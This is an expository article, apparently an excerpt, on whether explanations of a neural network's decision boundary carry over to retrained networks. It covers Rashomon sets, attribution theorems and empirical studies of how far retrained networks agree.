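# Whether explanations of a model's decision boundary transfer across similarly trained networks

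## Background: the inference from similar training to shared explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many internal values, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its weights, so researchers have built methods that explain its decisions in simpler terms. Each explanation describes one network, but developers regularly retrain their networks, and people who receive an explanation often assume that it also holds for the next network because the two were trained the same way and behave alike.

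### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A lender could decide on small loans with a very simple classifier that averages two numbers, an applicant's monthly bank deposits and monthly salary. This average is the applicant's score, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a decision threshold of 2,000 euros. An applicant with deposits of 1,800 and a salary of 1,800 scores 1,800, so the lender turns her down by a margin of 200 (the distance between score and threshold).

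We can plot every possible applicant on a graph, with deposits on the horizontal axis and salary on the vertical axis. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes, which here is the straight line where deposits and salary add up to 4,000. A neural network that sorts inputs into two classes also has a score, a threshold and a boundary. But its input may have thousands of features (a small photograph has at least one for every pixel), and its boundary is a curved surface in a space with too many dimensions to draw, which is why people want explanations of it.

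### What an explanation claims about the boundary

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. For the lender's average, each of the two features counts for half. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Attributions describe the boundary only indirectly. Some methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score changes as each feature changes. Close to the boundary, the gradient shows which direction crosses it most quickly, because a small change in a feature with a large gradient changes the score more than the same change in other features.

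A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would receive a different decision. For example, "With deposits of 2,200 and the same salary, you would have got the loan" implies that the decision boundary lies between the applicant's actual finances and the ones described. People also use counterfactuals as advice, so it matters whether this is true of the network that will handle the next application.

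The remaining kind is the local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ), where Rₓ is a region around x and gₓ is a simple classifier meant to match f in that region. The widely used method LIME fits a linear gₓ, whose boundary is flat. Anchors returns a box within which the decision mostly stays the same, which implies that the boundary mostly stays outside the box. Gradient methods also fit the definition if the gradient is treated as a linear classifier in a small ball around x. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, does not fit because it is unclear what region a SHAP explanation describes.

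A local explanation (Rₓ, gₓ) made for network f transfers to network f′ if gₓ matches f′ on Rₓ as closely as it matches f.

### What similar training fixes and what it leaves to chance

Similarly trained networks have the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and units), data and training procedure, but some randomness usually remains. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of examples, with the batches in shuffled order. Many procedures also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at every training step so that the network does not come to rely on a few of them.

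In practice, all three sources of chance vary together from run to run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate them in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training pools of a hundred networks in which only one source varies, plus a pool in which all three vary. This design can show whether the source that changes the networks' decisions is also the one that changes their explanations.

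*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classifies the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) as an arbitrary choice, one whose effect the developer learns only after training. It distinguishes arbitrary choices from intentional ones, which developers make for a known effect, and conventional ones, which they make from habit or for lack of an alternative. A developer has no reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18, so if an explanation changes with the seed, part of what a loan applicant is told depends on a choice the lender cannot justify.

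### Models that are equally good

Very different models can fit the same data equally well, and this was known before the current interest in neural networks. The statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His main example is a linear regression that uses the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them have an error within one percent of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three hypothetical equations that together use fourteen variables, only one of which appears in more than one equation.

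Breiman had also seen the effect in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima (points where training settled) with about equal test error, "each of which gave a different picture". This was a small retraining experiment, but Breiman described it in only two sentences and did not say how much the pictures differed.

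Later authors turned the effect into a definition. Fix a class of models F, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε },

where err is the share of wrong decisions on some dataset. The details vary. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure error on the training data, while *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses test data and any reference model that performs satisfactorily. Apicella and colleagues compare each network with the best one in the pool they trained, since computing the full set for a neural network is generally intractable.

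A Rashomon set consists of models with about equal accuracy, however they were trained. It includes networks retrained with the same procedure, but also models with a very different form and models built deliberately to disagree. So a contradiction between two members of the set does not by itself show that two runs of the same procedure would contradict each other.

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between equally accurate models about the decision on individual inputs. Explanation multiplicity is disagreement between their explanations, which can occur even when their decisions agree. Apicella and colleagues use a narrower term, decision-basis multiplicity, for models that put the same input in the same class based on different features. They measure it by comparing attributions, but warn that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. *Same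 Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) both state that the amount of one multiplicity does not reliably indicate the amount of the other. Both cite the same earlier work by Brunet and colleagues for this claim, so they provide little independent support for it.

### The inference in four steps

Put in full, the reasoning that takes people from similar training to a shared explanation runs like this:

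1. Networks trained in the same way reach about the same accuracy.
2. So they make the same decisions on the inputs that anyone has tested.
3. So their decision boundaries coincide everywhere, including where nobody has tested.
4. So an explanation that is true of one network is true of the other.

The accuracy of two classifiers limits how often they can disagree, because they can differ only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. If one errs on 4 percent of a dataset and the other on 5 percent, they disagree on at most 9 percent of it. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that a model in the Rashomon set of the most accurate model f₀ disagrees with f₀ on at most 2·err(f₀) + ε of the data. This limit is low for very accurate networks but high for mediocre ones, and models can reach it. They construct a dataset of 100 points on which four linear classifiers are each right 75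 times, the best any linear classifier can do, and every two of them disagree on 50 points.

The inference from tested inputs to all inputs is much more doubtful. Sampling theory gives some support for inputs from the same source as the test data. If two networks agree on all of 3,000 randomly drawn test inputs, one can say with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.1 percent of further inputs from that source. But explanations largely concern inputs from elsewhere. A counterfactual changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, whether or not such a case ever occurs. Several attribution methods blank out part of an image and measure the change in the score. The results of these methods depend on where the boundary lies in regions the test data may never cover.

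If two networks had identical decision boundaries, a counterfactual for one would transfer to the other by definition. Attributions might still not transfer, because many attribution methods use the network's score, and networks with the same boundary can have different scores on either side of it.

One reason for the inference is that training pushes all the networks towards the same labels on the same examples, starting from weights of the same kind. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, a comment on Breiman's essay, D'Amour (2021) rejects a second reason, the hope that the better a model predicts, the fewer ways it can work internally. He argues that the gains of the previous decade came from searching ever larger families of models, which turned out to contain many more ways of predicting well than researchers had imagined, some of them bizarre. His own evidence comes from networks that had nearly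 the same test accuracy but reacted quite differently to, for example, pixelated images, though they usually differed only in their random initial weights.

### Two networks that agree on every test

The inference can fail completely. Suppose every past applicant's only income was a salary, all of it paid into one account. Deposits then equal salary in every file the lender holds. Network A decides on deposits and network B on salary, both with a threshold of 2,000. If we plot deposits on the horizontal axis and salary on the vertical axis, A's boundary is a vertical line and B's is a horizontal one. All the data lie on the diagonal, and both boundaries cross it at the same point. A and B therefore give every applicant in the files the same score and the same decision, however the lender divides the files into training and test sets.

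The applicant whose salary and deposits are both 1,800 asks what she should change. According to an explanation made for A, she should raise her deposits by 200. She takes in a lodger who pays 300 a month, which raises her deposits to 2,100 but leaves her salary unchanged. A then approves the loan. But if the lender has since retrained and now uses B, B still rejects her. Both explanations were accurate for their own networks, but neither transferred to the other.

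Marx and colleagues illustrate Breiman's idea with much the same situation, in which two classifiers agree on all the training data but give conflicting importance to the two features.

A and B are the two extremes of a family of classifiers that give weight w to deposits and 1 − w to salary, with w = 1 for A and w = 0 for B. Where both features have the same value t, the score is t for any w. The attribution to deposits is w, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. The rise in deposits that our applicant needs is 200/w, which is 200 euros for A, 400 for the plain average and 2,000 if w is 0.1. For B, no rise in deposits is enough.

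For a linear model, we can say where w comes from. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weight of a feature in proportion to that feature's value. When two features always have equal values, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore determines the sum of the two weights, while their difference stays at its random initial value unless the developer adds a penalty that shrinks weights over time. The seed thus decides which feature counts for more. But if the initial weights are small, their difference is small too, and most runs end near an even split, with explanations that roughly agree. Pure cases such as A and B would need large initial weights or some other influence. Only experiments can show how far real networks spread along such a family.

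### The argument from robustness

Philosophers of science have long held that a result deserves more trust when several independent routes lead to it. The standard example is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Several different methods of measuring it agreed, which would have been very unlikely if there were no molecules. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, shows that if each of m independent routes fails with probability p, all of them fail with probability pᵐ, so three routes that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in a thousand. Retrained networks can look like such routes. If twenty separate training runs produce networks that all decide alike, an explanation of one of them seems unlikely to be a fluke.

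Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply robustness to explanations. They ask first that each explanation method give similar explanations for similar models and distinct explanations for distinct ones, and then that several methods agree about one network. A saliency map, they write, "should explain two very similarly trained convolutional nets similarly" (convolutional networks are a type common in image recognition). In symbols, if D(f, f′) < ε then d(X(f), X(f′)) < δ, where X(f) is the explanation of f, D is the distance between models, and d is the distance between explanations. For D they suggest a distance between the models' outputs, though they allow that one may sometimes need to consider the architecture too.

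The lender's networks pose a problem for this requirement. If we compute D from outputs on the files, the distance between A and B is zero. A method that correctly attributes A's decisions to deposits and B's to salary then violates the requirement, while a method that gives deposits and salary equal weight in both networks satisfies it and is wrong about both. The demand for distinct explanations does not help, since it applies only to models that are already distinct under D. It does catch explanations that barely depend on the network and would therefore "transfer" to any network. Schuster and Boge cite a comparison in which most kinds of saliency map looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. They concede that consistency does not guarantee correctness, but defend it as generally the only check available, because nobody has the true explanation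 to compare with.

The robustness argument depends on independence. Wimsatt calls robustness illusory when people presume that the routes to a result are independent and they are not. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give the example of the mesosome, a supposed organelle that biologists observed in bacteria from the 1950s on, using light and electron microscopes and several ways of preparing the samples. Most scientists now think it was an artefact of the preparation. On Stegenga and Menon's account, the pieces of evidence must be probabilistically independent given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, and using different materials and instruments is not enough to ensure this. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When findings are independent in this sense,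 their ratios multiply, so two findings with ratios of 3 and 4 have a joint ratio of 12. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, doubts that scientific models can be independent in the way that one prominent defence of robustness requires.

Retrained networks have independent seeds but share nearly everything else. Because the seeds are independent, if a researcher explains twenty networks one by one and the explanations agree, that is good evidence about a twenty-first network trained by the same procedure. It is not evidence that the explanation method is right, since the same method produced all twenty explanations. But the four-step inference starts from agreement between decisions, and in the lender's case that agreement is no evidence that two networks rely on the same feature. They would agree on every file whether or not they did, because the features are equal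 in every file. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and another ten thousand such files would leave it at 1. An applicant with a lodger would separate A from B, but the files contain no such applicant.

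## Theory: what identical decisions imply about explanations

How much of an explanation must carry over from one network to another depends on how closely the two agree. They may give the same score to every possible input, give different scores but make the same decision on every possible input, or make the same decisions only on the tested inputs. Functions of a single number x are enough to show the difference. In the examples, the threshold is 0, so a positive score means approval and a negative score means rejection.

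### The same score for every input

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes none of the network's scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They point out that training can end at either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on the initialization. They argue that an attribution method should give such networks identical attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance.

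Any method that only feeds inputs to the network and records the scores satisfies this condition, apart from noise if it samples at random, as LIME does. Gradients satisfy it too, because they depend only on the function the network computes. So does integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. Each feature's attribution is its average gradient times its change from the baseline.

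Methods that apply their own rules at each layer can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Guided backpropagation works backward through the layers like a gradient calculation, but discards negative signals at every ReLU unit. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. One network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and another computes ReLU(x + 1) − 1. Both scores equal x, so both gradients are 1. At x = −0.5, guided backpropagation also gives 1 for the second network. In the first, the only active unit is ReLU(−x), which enters the score with a minus sign, so the method discards its signal and gives 0. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two other methods of this type, can also give functionally identical models different attributions, according to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022).

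Two networks can also give the same probabilities but have different explanations, if the explanations are computed from the raw class scores. Most classifiers compute these scores, called logits, and turn them into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. A network with logits x and 0 therefore gives the same probabilities as one with logits 0 and −x, but the gradient of the first class's logit is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged but can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. So two trainings of a network could produce the same probabilities and different logit gradients, a possibility that *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution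 Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises.

Retrained networks will hardly ever have exactly equal scores, and nearly equal scores can have very different gradients. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a score changes the score by at most 0.01 but changes its gradient by up to 10. Integrated gradients have the same weakness with two or more features. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), adding 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to the score raises the attribution of x₁ by 10 and lowers that of x₂ by 10.

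SHAP values are much steadier in this respect. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected score when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Each change is a difference between two average scores. So if two networks' scores never differ by more than 0.01, their SHAP values never differ by more than 0.02, as long as both calculations use the same background data.

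### The same decision for every input

Let f(x) = x and h(x) = x/(1 + x²). Both are positive exactly when x is positive, so they give the same decision for every x and share the boundary at 0. An applicant at x = −2 has to raise x by 2 to reach the boundary under either score. So the nearest counterfactual transfers along with the boundary, provided the distance measure is the same.

The gradIents at x = −2 are 1 for f and −0.12 for h. Under h, the applicant's score falls from −0.4 at x = −2 to −0.5 at x = −1, then rises towards 0. This also affects counterfactuals, since many programs search for them by following the gradient. Starting from −2, such a program reaches the boundary of f, but under h it moves to ever lower values of x and never crosses the boundary. The nearest counterfactual is the same for both models, but a search that relies on the score may find it for only one of them.

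At the boundary itself, the gradients are less free. If both scores have a nonzero gradient at a boundary point, both gradients are perpendicular to the shared boundary and point to its positive side, and only their lengths can differ. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that this constraint disappears a short distance away. Let h be a score whose sign gives the decision, and let g be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, which need have nothing to do with h. Then for every ε > 0 there is a score ĥ such that

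- ĥ gives the same decision as h on every input, and
- ∇ĥ(x) = ∇g(x) for every x that is more than ε/2 from the boundary.

The proof constructs ĥ in three steps. It first divides the input space into connected regions in which h always makes the same decision. It then adds a constant to g in each region so that it has the same sign as h. For a small constant c > 0, the result is g − inf g + c where h is positive, which is at least c, and g − sup g − c where h is negative, which is at most −c. Adding a constant leaves the gradient of g unchanged. The shifted pieces do not meet at the boundary, so the last step multiplies them by 2d(x)/ε wherever the distance d(x) to the boundary is at most ε/2. This factor is 1 at the edge of that strip and 0 at the boundary, so it joins the pieces without changing any sign.

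For example, take f(x) = x again and let g(x) = sin x, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The new score is sin x + 1.1 above x = 0.1 and sin x − 1.1 below x = −0.1. Between these points we multiply the shifted sine by 10|x|. The decisions are unchanged, but the gradient is now cos x outside this interval, which is −1 at x = 3.14 and +1 at x = 6.28. An attribution based on this gradient would show x lowering the score of one approved applicant and raising the score of the other, whereas under f it would show x raising both.

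In the theorem as printed, a single ĥ works for every ε, but the function in the proof depends on ε. "Almost everywhere" therefore means everywhere outside an arbitrarily thin strip. Black and colleagues also want a ReLU network to be able to compute ĥ, but such networks compute piecewise linear functions, so they can usually only approximate it.

A more serious objection is that training works on scores, and the constructed score is a poor one. The usual loss for a correctly approved input with score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)). For sin x + 1.1 this varies between 0.12 and 0.64, and further training would raise the score wherever the loss is high. Black and colleagues expect models with identical predictions to have similar loss, but their construction need not meet that condition. Even requiring equal loss would not make the gradients agree, because the small, fast ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) hardly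 changes the loss but changes the gradient a great deal. The gradients might agree if training tends to avoid such ripples, but the theorem includes no assumption about training.

### The same decisions on the tested inputs

Now compare f(x) = x − 2.5 with q(x) = x − 2.5 − 3·sin(2πx), and suppose that the test set consists of whole numbers. The sine is 0 at each of them, so f and q give every test point the same score. Both reject x = 1, where the gradient is 1 for f and about −18 for q. The nearest counterfactual under f is to raise x to 2.5, while under q it is to lower x to about 0.91. An explanation of f would send the applicant in the wrong direction under q.

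A larger test set does not remove the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a general construction that shows why. For any finite sample drawn from a continuous distribution and any input x₀ outside the sample, some ball around x₀ contains no sample points. Inside that ball, we can replace a function with one that has a different gradient at x₀ and joins the original smoothly near the edge. This leaves every score on the sample unchanged.

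To rule out a nearby boundary, we need a limit on how steep the score can be. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, an input with margin m has no boundary closer than m/L. The margin at x = 1 is 1.5 under both functions. For f, L is 1, so the decision cannot change within a distance of 1.5. For q, L is about 20, so the guaranteed distance is only about 0.08. Two networks with the same test scores can therefore have very different guaranteed distances to the nearest boundary, and we cannot determine L from the tests.

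Agreement on the whole data distribution is a stronger condition than agreement on a sample, but weaker than agreement everywhere. SHAP calculates an expected score by filling in values for unknown features. The off-manifold version draws these values without regard to the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur. The on-manifold version uses only values that occur together with the known ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that any two models with the same outputs on the data distribution have the same on-manifold SHAP values, though their off-manifold SHAP values can differ.

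The lender's networks illustrate the drawback. Network A scores applicants on deposits and network B on salary, and the two amounts are equal in every file. Suppose their average is 2,400. For an applicant with 1,800 of each, the off-manifold values under A are −600 for deposits and 0 for salary, and under B they are the reverse. The on-manifold values are −300 for each feature under both networks. This explanation transfers, but it attributes half of A's decision to salary, which A does not use. It therefore does not show how A's score would change if the applicant took in a lodger, whose rent would raise deposits but not salary.

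On-manifold values have an advantage when a developer wants to hide a model's dependence on a feature. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes a model that was altered to conceal its dependence on sex but still made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 percent of the data. The altered model's off-manifold value for sex was zero, but its on-manifold values were similar to the original's.

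### Features that never vary in the tests

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) use the same gap between tested and untested inputs to prove a theorem about certification. They consider a certification distribution P, from which the test data come, and a deployment distribution P′. A prediction-side certificate is anything computable from the joint distribution of inputs, true labels and model outputs under P, such as accuracy or calibration (whether, for example, events given an 80 percent probability happen 80 percent of the time). They define the fidelity of a model's explanation as 1 minus the distance between the model's sensitivity profile, built from the gradients of its score, and a reference profile.

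They prove that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there are two models f and f′ and distributions P and P′ such that:

1. every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′;
2. the fidelity is 1 for f and at most 1 − β for f′;
3. under P′, the accuracy of f′ is lower than that of f by at least γ.

The proof uses a feature v that is always 0 under P. The model f gives v no weight, and f′ is identical except that it adds W·v to the score, so the two models' scores are equal under P. But their gradients differ by W in the direction of v, and if inputs at deployment have v = 1, f′ shifts their scores by W and decisions flip. In a numerical check with W = 8, accuracy at deployment fell from 0.82 to 0.41 and fidelity from 1 to below 0.19, although the models made identical predictions under P. A second theorem covers features that vary a little under P. If the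 standard deviation of v is at most ε, the certificates can differ, but the difference vanishes as ε goes to 0.

Shakhovska and colleagues describe the pair as an existence witness and do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. They conclude that an auditor must examine the model's structure to detect the problem, and that models that can only be queried cannot be certified against it before deployment. These conclusions go further than the theorem. An auditor who can choose the queries could set v to 1 and see the decision flip without access to the weights. The theorem excludes this test only because it restricts certificates to inputs drawn from P. In practice, it is hard to know which of thousands of features, or which combination of them, to try.

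### Trees and linear models

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, claims that models of different kinds not only can but must, on average, disagree in their attributions, even when their decisions agree. The theorem compares linear models with tree-based models, which split the data by one feature at a time. The agreement between two models is the Spearman correlation of their SHAP values, which is 1 if both put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The agreement gap Δ is the average correlation between two tree models minus the average correlation between a tree model and a linear one, counting only pairs with identical decisions on the dataset. By the theorem, if the process that generates the data contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, then Δ is at least some constant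 c > 0 and does not vanish as the dataset grows. Δ also does not depend on how the data are split for training, and does not shrink as interactions get stronger.

Four lemmas support this:

1. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), its weight times its distance from the mean, so no other feature affects it.
2. In a tree model trained on data with an interaction, the SHAP value also contains a term that depends on the other feature.
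3. As the dataset grows, the correlation between two tree models with identical decisions goes to 1.
4. The correlation between a tree model and a linear one stays below 1 by an amount proportional to the strength of the interaction.

Lemma 3 matters most for retrained models, since it would guarantee that attributions transfer within a class. But its proof starts from agreement on decisions (0 or 1), while Lemma 1 computes SHAP from scores, which can differ even when the decisions are the same.

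Attributions can still differ between models that make identical decisions, even within the same model class. Let a and b be independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compare the scores 2a + b − 2.5 and a + 2b − 2.5. Both are positive only when a and b are both 1, so the decisions agree on every possible input and therefore on datasets of any size. A tree with two levels of splits can represent either score exactly, so both models can belong to the same class. At a = b = 1, the SHAP values of a and b are 1 and 0.5 under the first score and 0.5 and 1 under the second, so the correlation between the two sets of attributions is −1.

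One could instead compute SHAP from the 0-or-1 decisions. The proof of Lemma 3 would then be sound through the step showing that the SHAP values converge. But the same reasoning would show that they also converge for a tree model and a linear model with identical decisions, so there would be no gap for the theorem to explain.

The other repair is to assume that training drives both tree models' scores towards the same function. Thackshanaramana appeals to learning theory for this, and it is plausible for flexible models with a suitable loss and a lot of data. But then any agreement between explanations would follow from the convergence of scores, without needing the models to make identical decisions. Even this assumption is not quite enough, because the proof treats rank correlation as continuous. If two features have equal SHAP values in the limit, even a tiny difference between two models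 can reverse their order, however much data there is. The supporting experiment compares XGBoost, a tree-based method, with itself under different seeds, at default settings where the seed has almost no effect.

Lemma 4 also has problems. With the same two features, suppose the true score is 2a + b + ab − 2.5, which contains an interaction. The best linear fit is 2.5a + 1.5b − 2.75. It makes the same decisions and puts the SHAP values of a and b in the same order on all four inputs, so the correlation is 1 and the gap is zero. Continuous features make reversals more likely, but they also make identical decisions hard to achieve, because a tree's boundary is made of steps and cannot follow a slanted line exactly. The contrast between Lemmas 1 and 2 still holds. A tree model's attributions can reflect interactions and a linear model's cannot, which is a good reason to expect the attributions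 to differ but does not prove that they always do.

### What the seed alone can change

Networks that differ only by seed can represent exactly the same functions, so the gap between trees and linear models does not apply to them, and Thackshanaramana places the differences between them outside the theorem. The results on equal scores hold for any two models, including retrained ones. The theorem on arbitrary gradients and the separation theorem also allow both models to have the same architecture, but neither theorem gives the probability that two seeds would produce such a pair.

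Different random seeds could produce the kind of difference described in the separation theorem. Suppose an input feature is 0 in every training example, as a corner pixel may be in a set of scanned digits. Without a penalty on weights, gradient descent leaves the weights attached to that feature at their random initial values, just as it leaves the difference between the lender's two weights unchanged. Two networks trained from different seeds then differ in how they use this pixel, just as f and f′ differ. Initial weights are usually small, so a single pixel will rarely have an effect as large as that of W = 8, but a large group of such pixels, amplified by later layers, could matter.

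Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated and play symmetric roles in the data, no explanation method can rank them in a way that is faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every training run, and complete if it never leaves two features tied. The order of importance of two such features can differ between runs of the same training procedure with different seeds. If one run relies more on deposits and another more on salary, a faithful and complete ranking has to change between the runs, so it is not stable.

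The size of the conflict depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees with correlation ρ between the two features, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of the favoured feature and the other, which is about 2 at ρ = 0.7 and 5 at ρ = 0.9. The derivation assumes, among other things, that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of splits that use it. For neural networks, they state only that the ratio depends on the initialization, which does not show how much a reversed ranking matters. If most runs divide attribution almost evenly between deposits and salary, the ranking can flip in half of all retrainings while the attributions barely change.

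## Measurements of how alike the decision boundaries of retrained networks are

Training the same network with different random seeds can in theory produce very different decision boundaries, and only measurement can show whether it usually does. Nobody can map the whole boundary of an image classifier because the input space is too large. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A grid with only two values per dimension would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points. Researchers therefore retrain a network and compare the networks' decisions at chosen inputs, or measure how far the boundary lies from an input.

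### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

Prediction agreement on test inputs is easy to measure, but it can be high just because both networks are accurate. Suppose two binary classifiers are each right on 95 percent of inputs and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95² = 90.25 percent of inputs, and both are wrong, and so agree, on another 0.05² = 0.25 percent, for a chance agreement of 90.5 percent. An observed agreement of 95 percent is a little under halfway from this baseline to perfect agreement.

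For retrained networks, the baseline is also a minimum. Let p(x) be the probability that a training run produces a network that gets input x wrong, and let R be the average of p(x) over all inputs, which is the average error rate. Two independent runs disagree on x with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaging this over the inputs gives

average agreement = 1 − 2R(1 − R) + 2·Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p(x) between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the average agreement between runs with 5 percent error cannot be below 90.5 percent. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, prove an equivalent limit.

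Agreement above the baseline therefore measures how unevenly errors fall on the inputs. Agreement stays at the baseline if all inputs are equally hard, and is perfect if every run misclassifies the same inputs. Audits that compare the decisions of retrained networks measure agreement, so one has to interpret their results relative to this baseline.

### Shared mistakes and a shared order of learning

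Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each stage of training, they calculated what share of the networks classified each image correctly. For most images the share was close to 0 or 1, meaning that nearly all the networks were wrong or nearly all were right. If their errors were independent, the shares would form a bell curve around the average accuracy. When the networks misclassified an image, they mostly chose the same wrong class.

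Hacohen and colleagues then averaged each image's share over all of training, so images that the networks learn early score high. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern architecture, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. Networks also learned examples in a similar order on many other image datasets and one text dataset, and when the groups trained on different random parts of the data.

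This is strong evidence that retrained networks make the same decisions on ordinary inputs far more often than their accuracy requires. The dataset alone does not explain this agreement, because AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated with the neural networks' order at only 0.35.

The shared learning order disappeared in some artificial cases. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, 100 networks all memorized the training images, but in no common order. The same happened with networks trained to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of points. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, found differences even between networks with one or two hidden units, trained on about 65 million synthetic examples with 32 yes-or-no features. Retrained pairs had equal average loss but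 gave different probabilities for individual inputs, and the differences were larger with ReLU units than with linear ones. Such differences can change an attribution even when they don't change any decision.

### Boundary variability and test error

Lei and colleagues define boundary variability as the probability that two training runs make different decisions on an input drawn from the data distribution. The measure equals 1 minus the average prediction agreement and, despite its name, does not locate the boundary. To get many inputs, they trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and used 100,000 of its images.

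Variability between training runs fell as networks trained for longer or on more examples (from 2,000 to 50,000), and test error followed a very similar curve. When 20 percent of the training labels were wrong, variability and test error both fell, rose and fell again during training. Across 50 network designs, the rank correlation between variability and test accuracy had an absolute value above 0.9. A developer could therefore use disagreement between runs to estimate which design is most accurate without labelled test data.

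Retrained networks with lower error rates agree on more inputs, and part of this relationship is arithmetic. When there are two classes, networks with an average error rate R disagree on at most 2R(1 − R) of inputs on average. Networks with many errors could still agree perfectly if they all made the same ones, but in experiments, retrained networks make some errors of their own, and they make fewer of these as their total error falls.

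### Decisions on a plane through three images

The comparisons so far concern images that resemble the training data. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked at what happens between such images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose three random CIFAR-10 training images, such as an airplane, a frog and a bird. Three points define a plane in the 3,072-dimensional space.
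2. Take 2,500 points from a rectangle in that plane around the three images. Each point is a blend a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃ with a + b + c = 1. Halfway between the airplane and the frog, for example, is a double exposure of the two.
3. Give each blend to the network and colour the point by the class it chooses. The decision boundary appears as the lines where colours meet.
4. Make the same map for a network trained from another seed, and calculate the share of points with the same colour.
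5. Average this share over 500 planes.

The reproducibility score measures how often networks' predictions agree on blended images. Maps of the decision regions looked similar across different seeds of one architecture, but not across different kinds of architecture. For the airplane, frog and bird images, for instance, the vision transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

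The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* compares the scores with agreement on ordinary test images and on randomly altered ones, such as cropped, rotated or blurred images. The table also gives the agreement expected if the networks' errors were independent. For two networks with accuracy a on ten classes, this is between a², if they never choose the same wrong class, and a² + (1 − a)², if they always choose the same wrong class when both err.

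| Architecture | Test accuracy (%) | Expected from independent errors (%) | Agreement on test images (%) | Agreement on altered images (%) | Agreement on planes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | not given | – | 96.24 | 84.79 | 86.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.30 | 90.8–91.0 | 95.96 | 84.02 | 83.74 |
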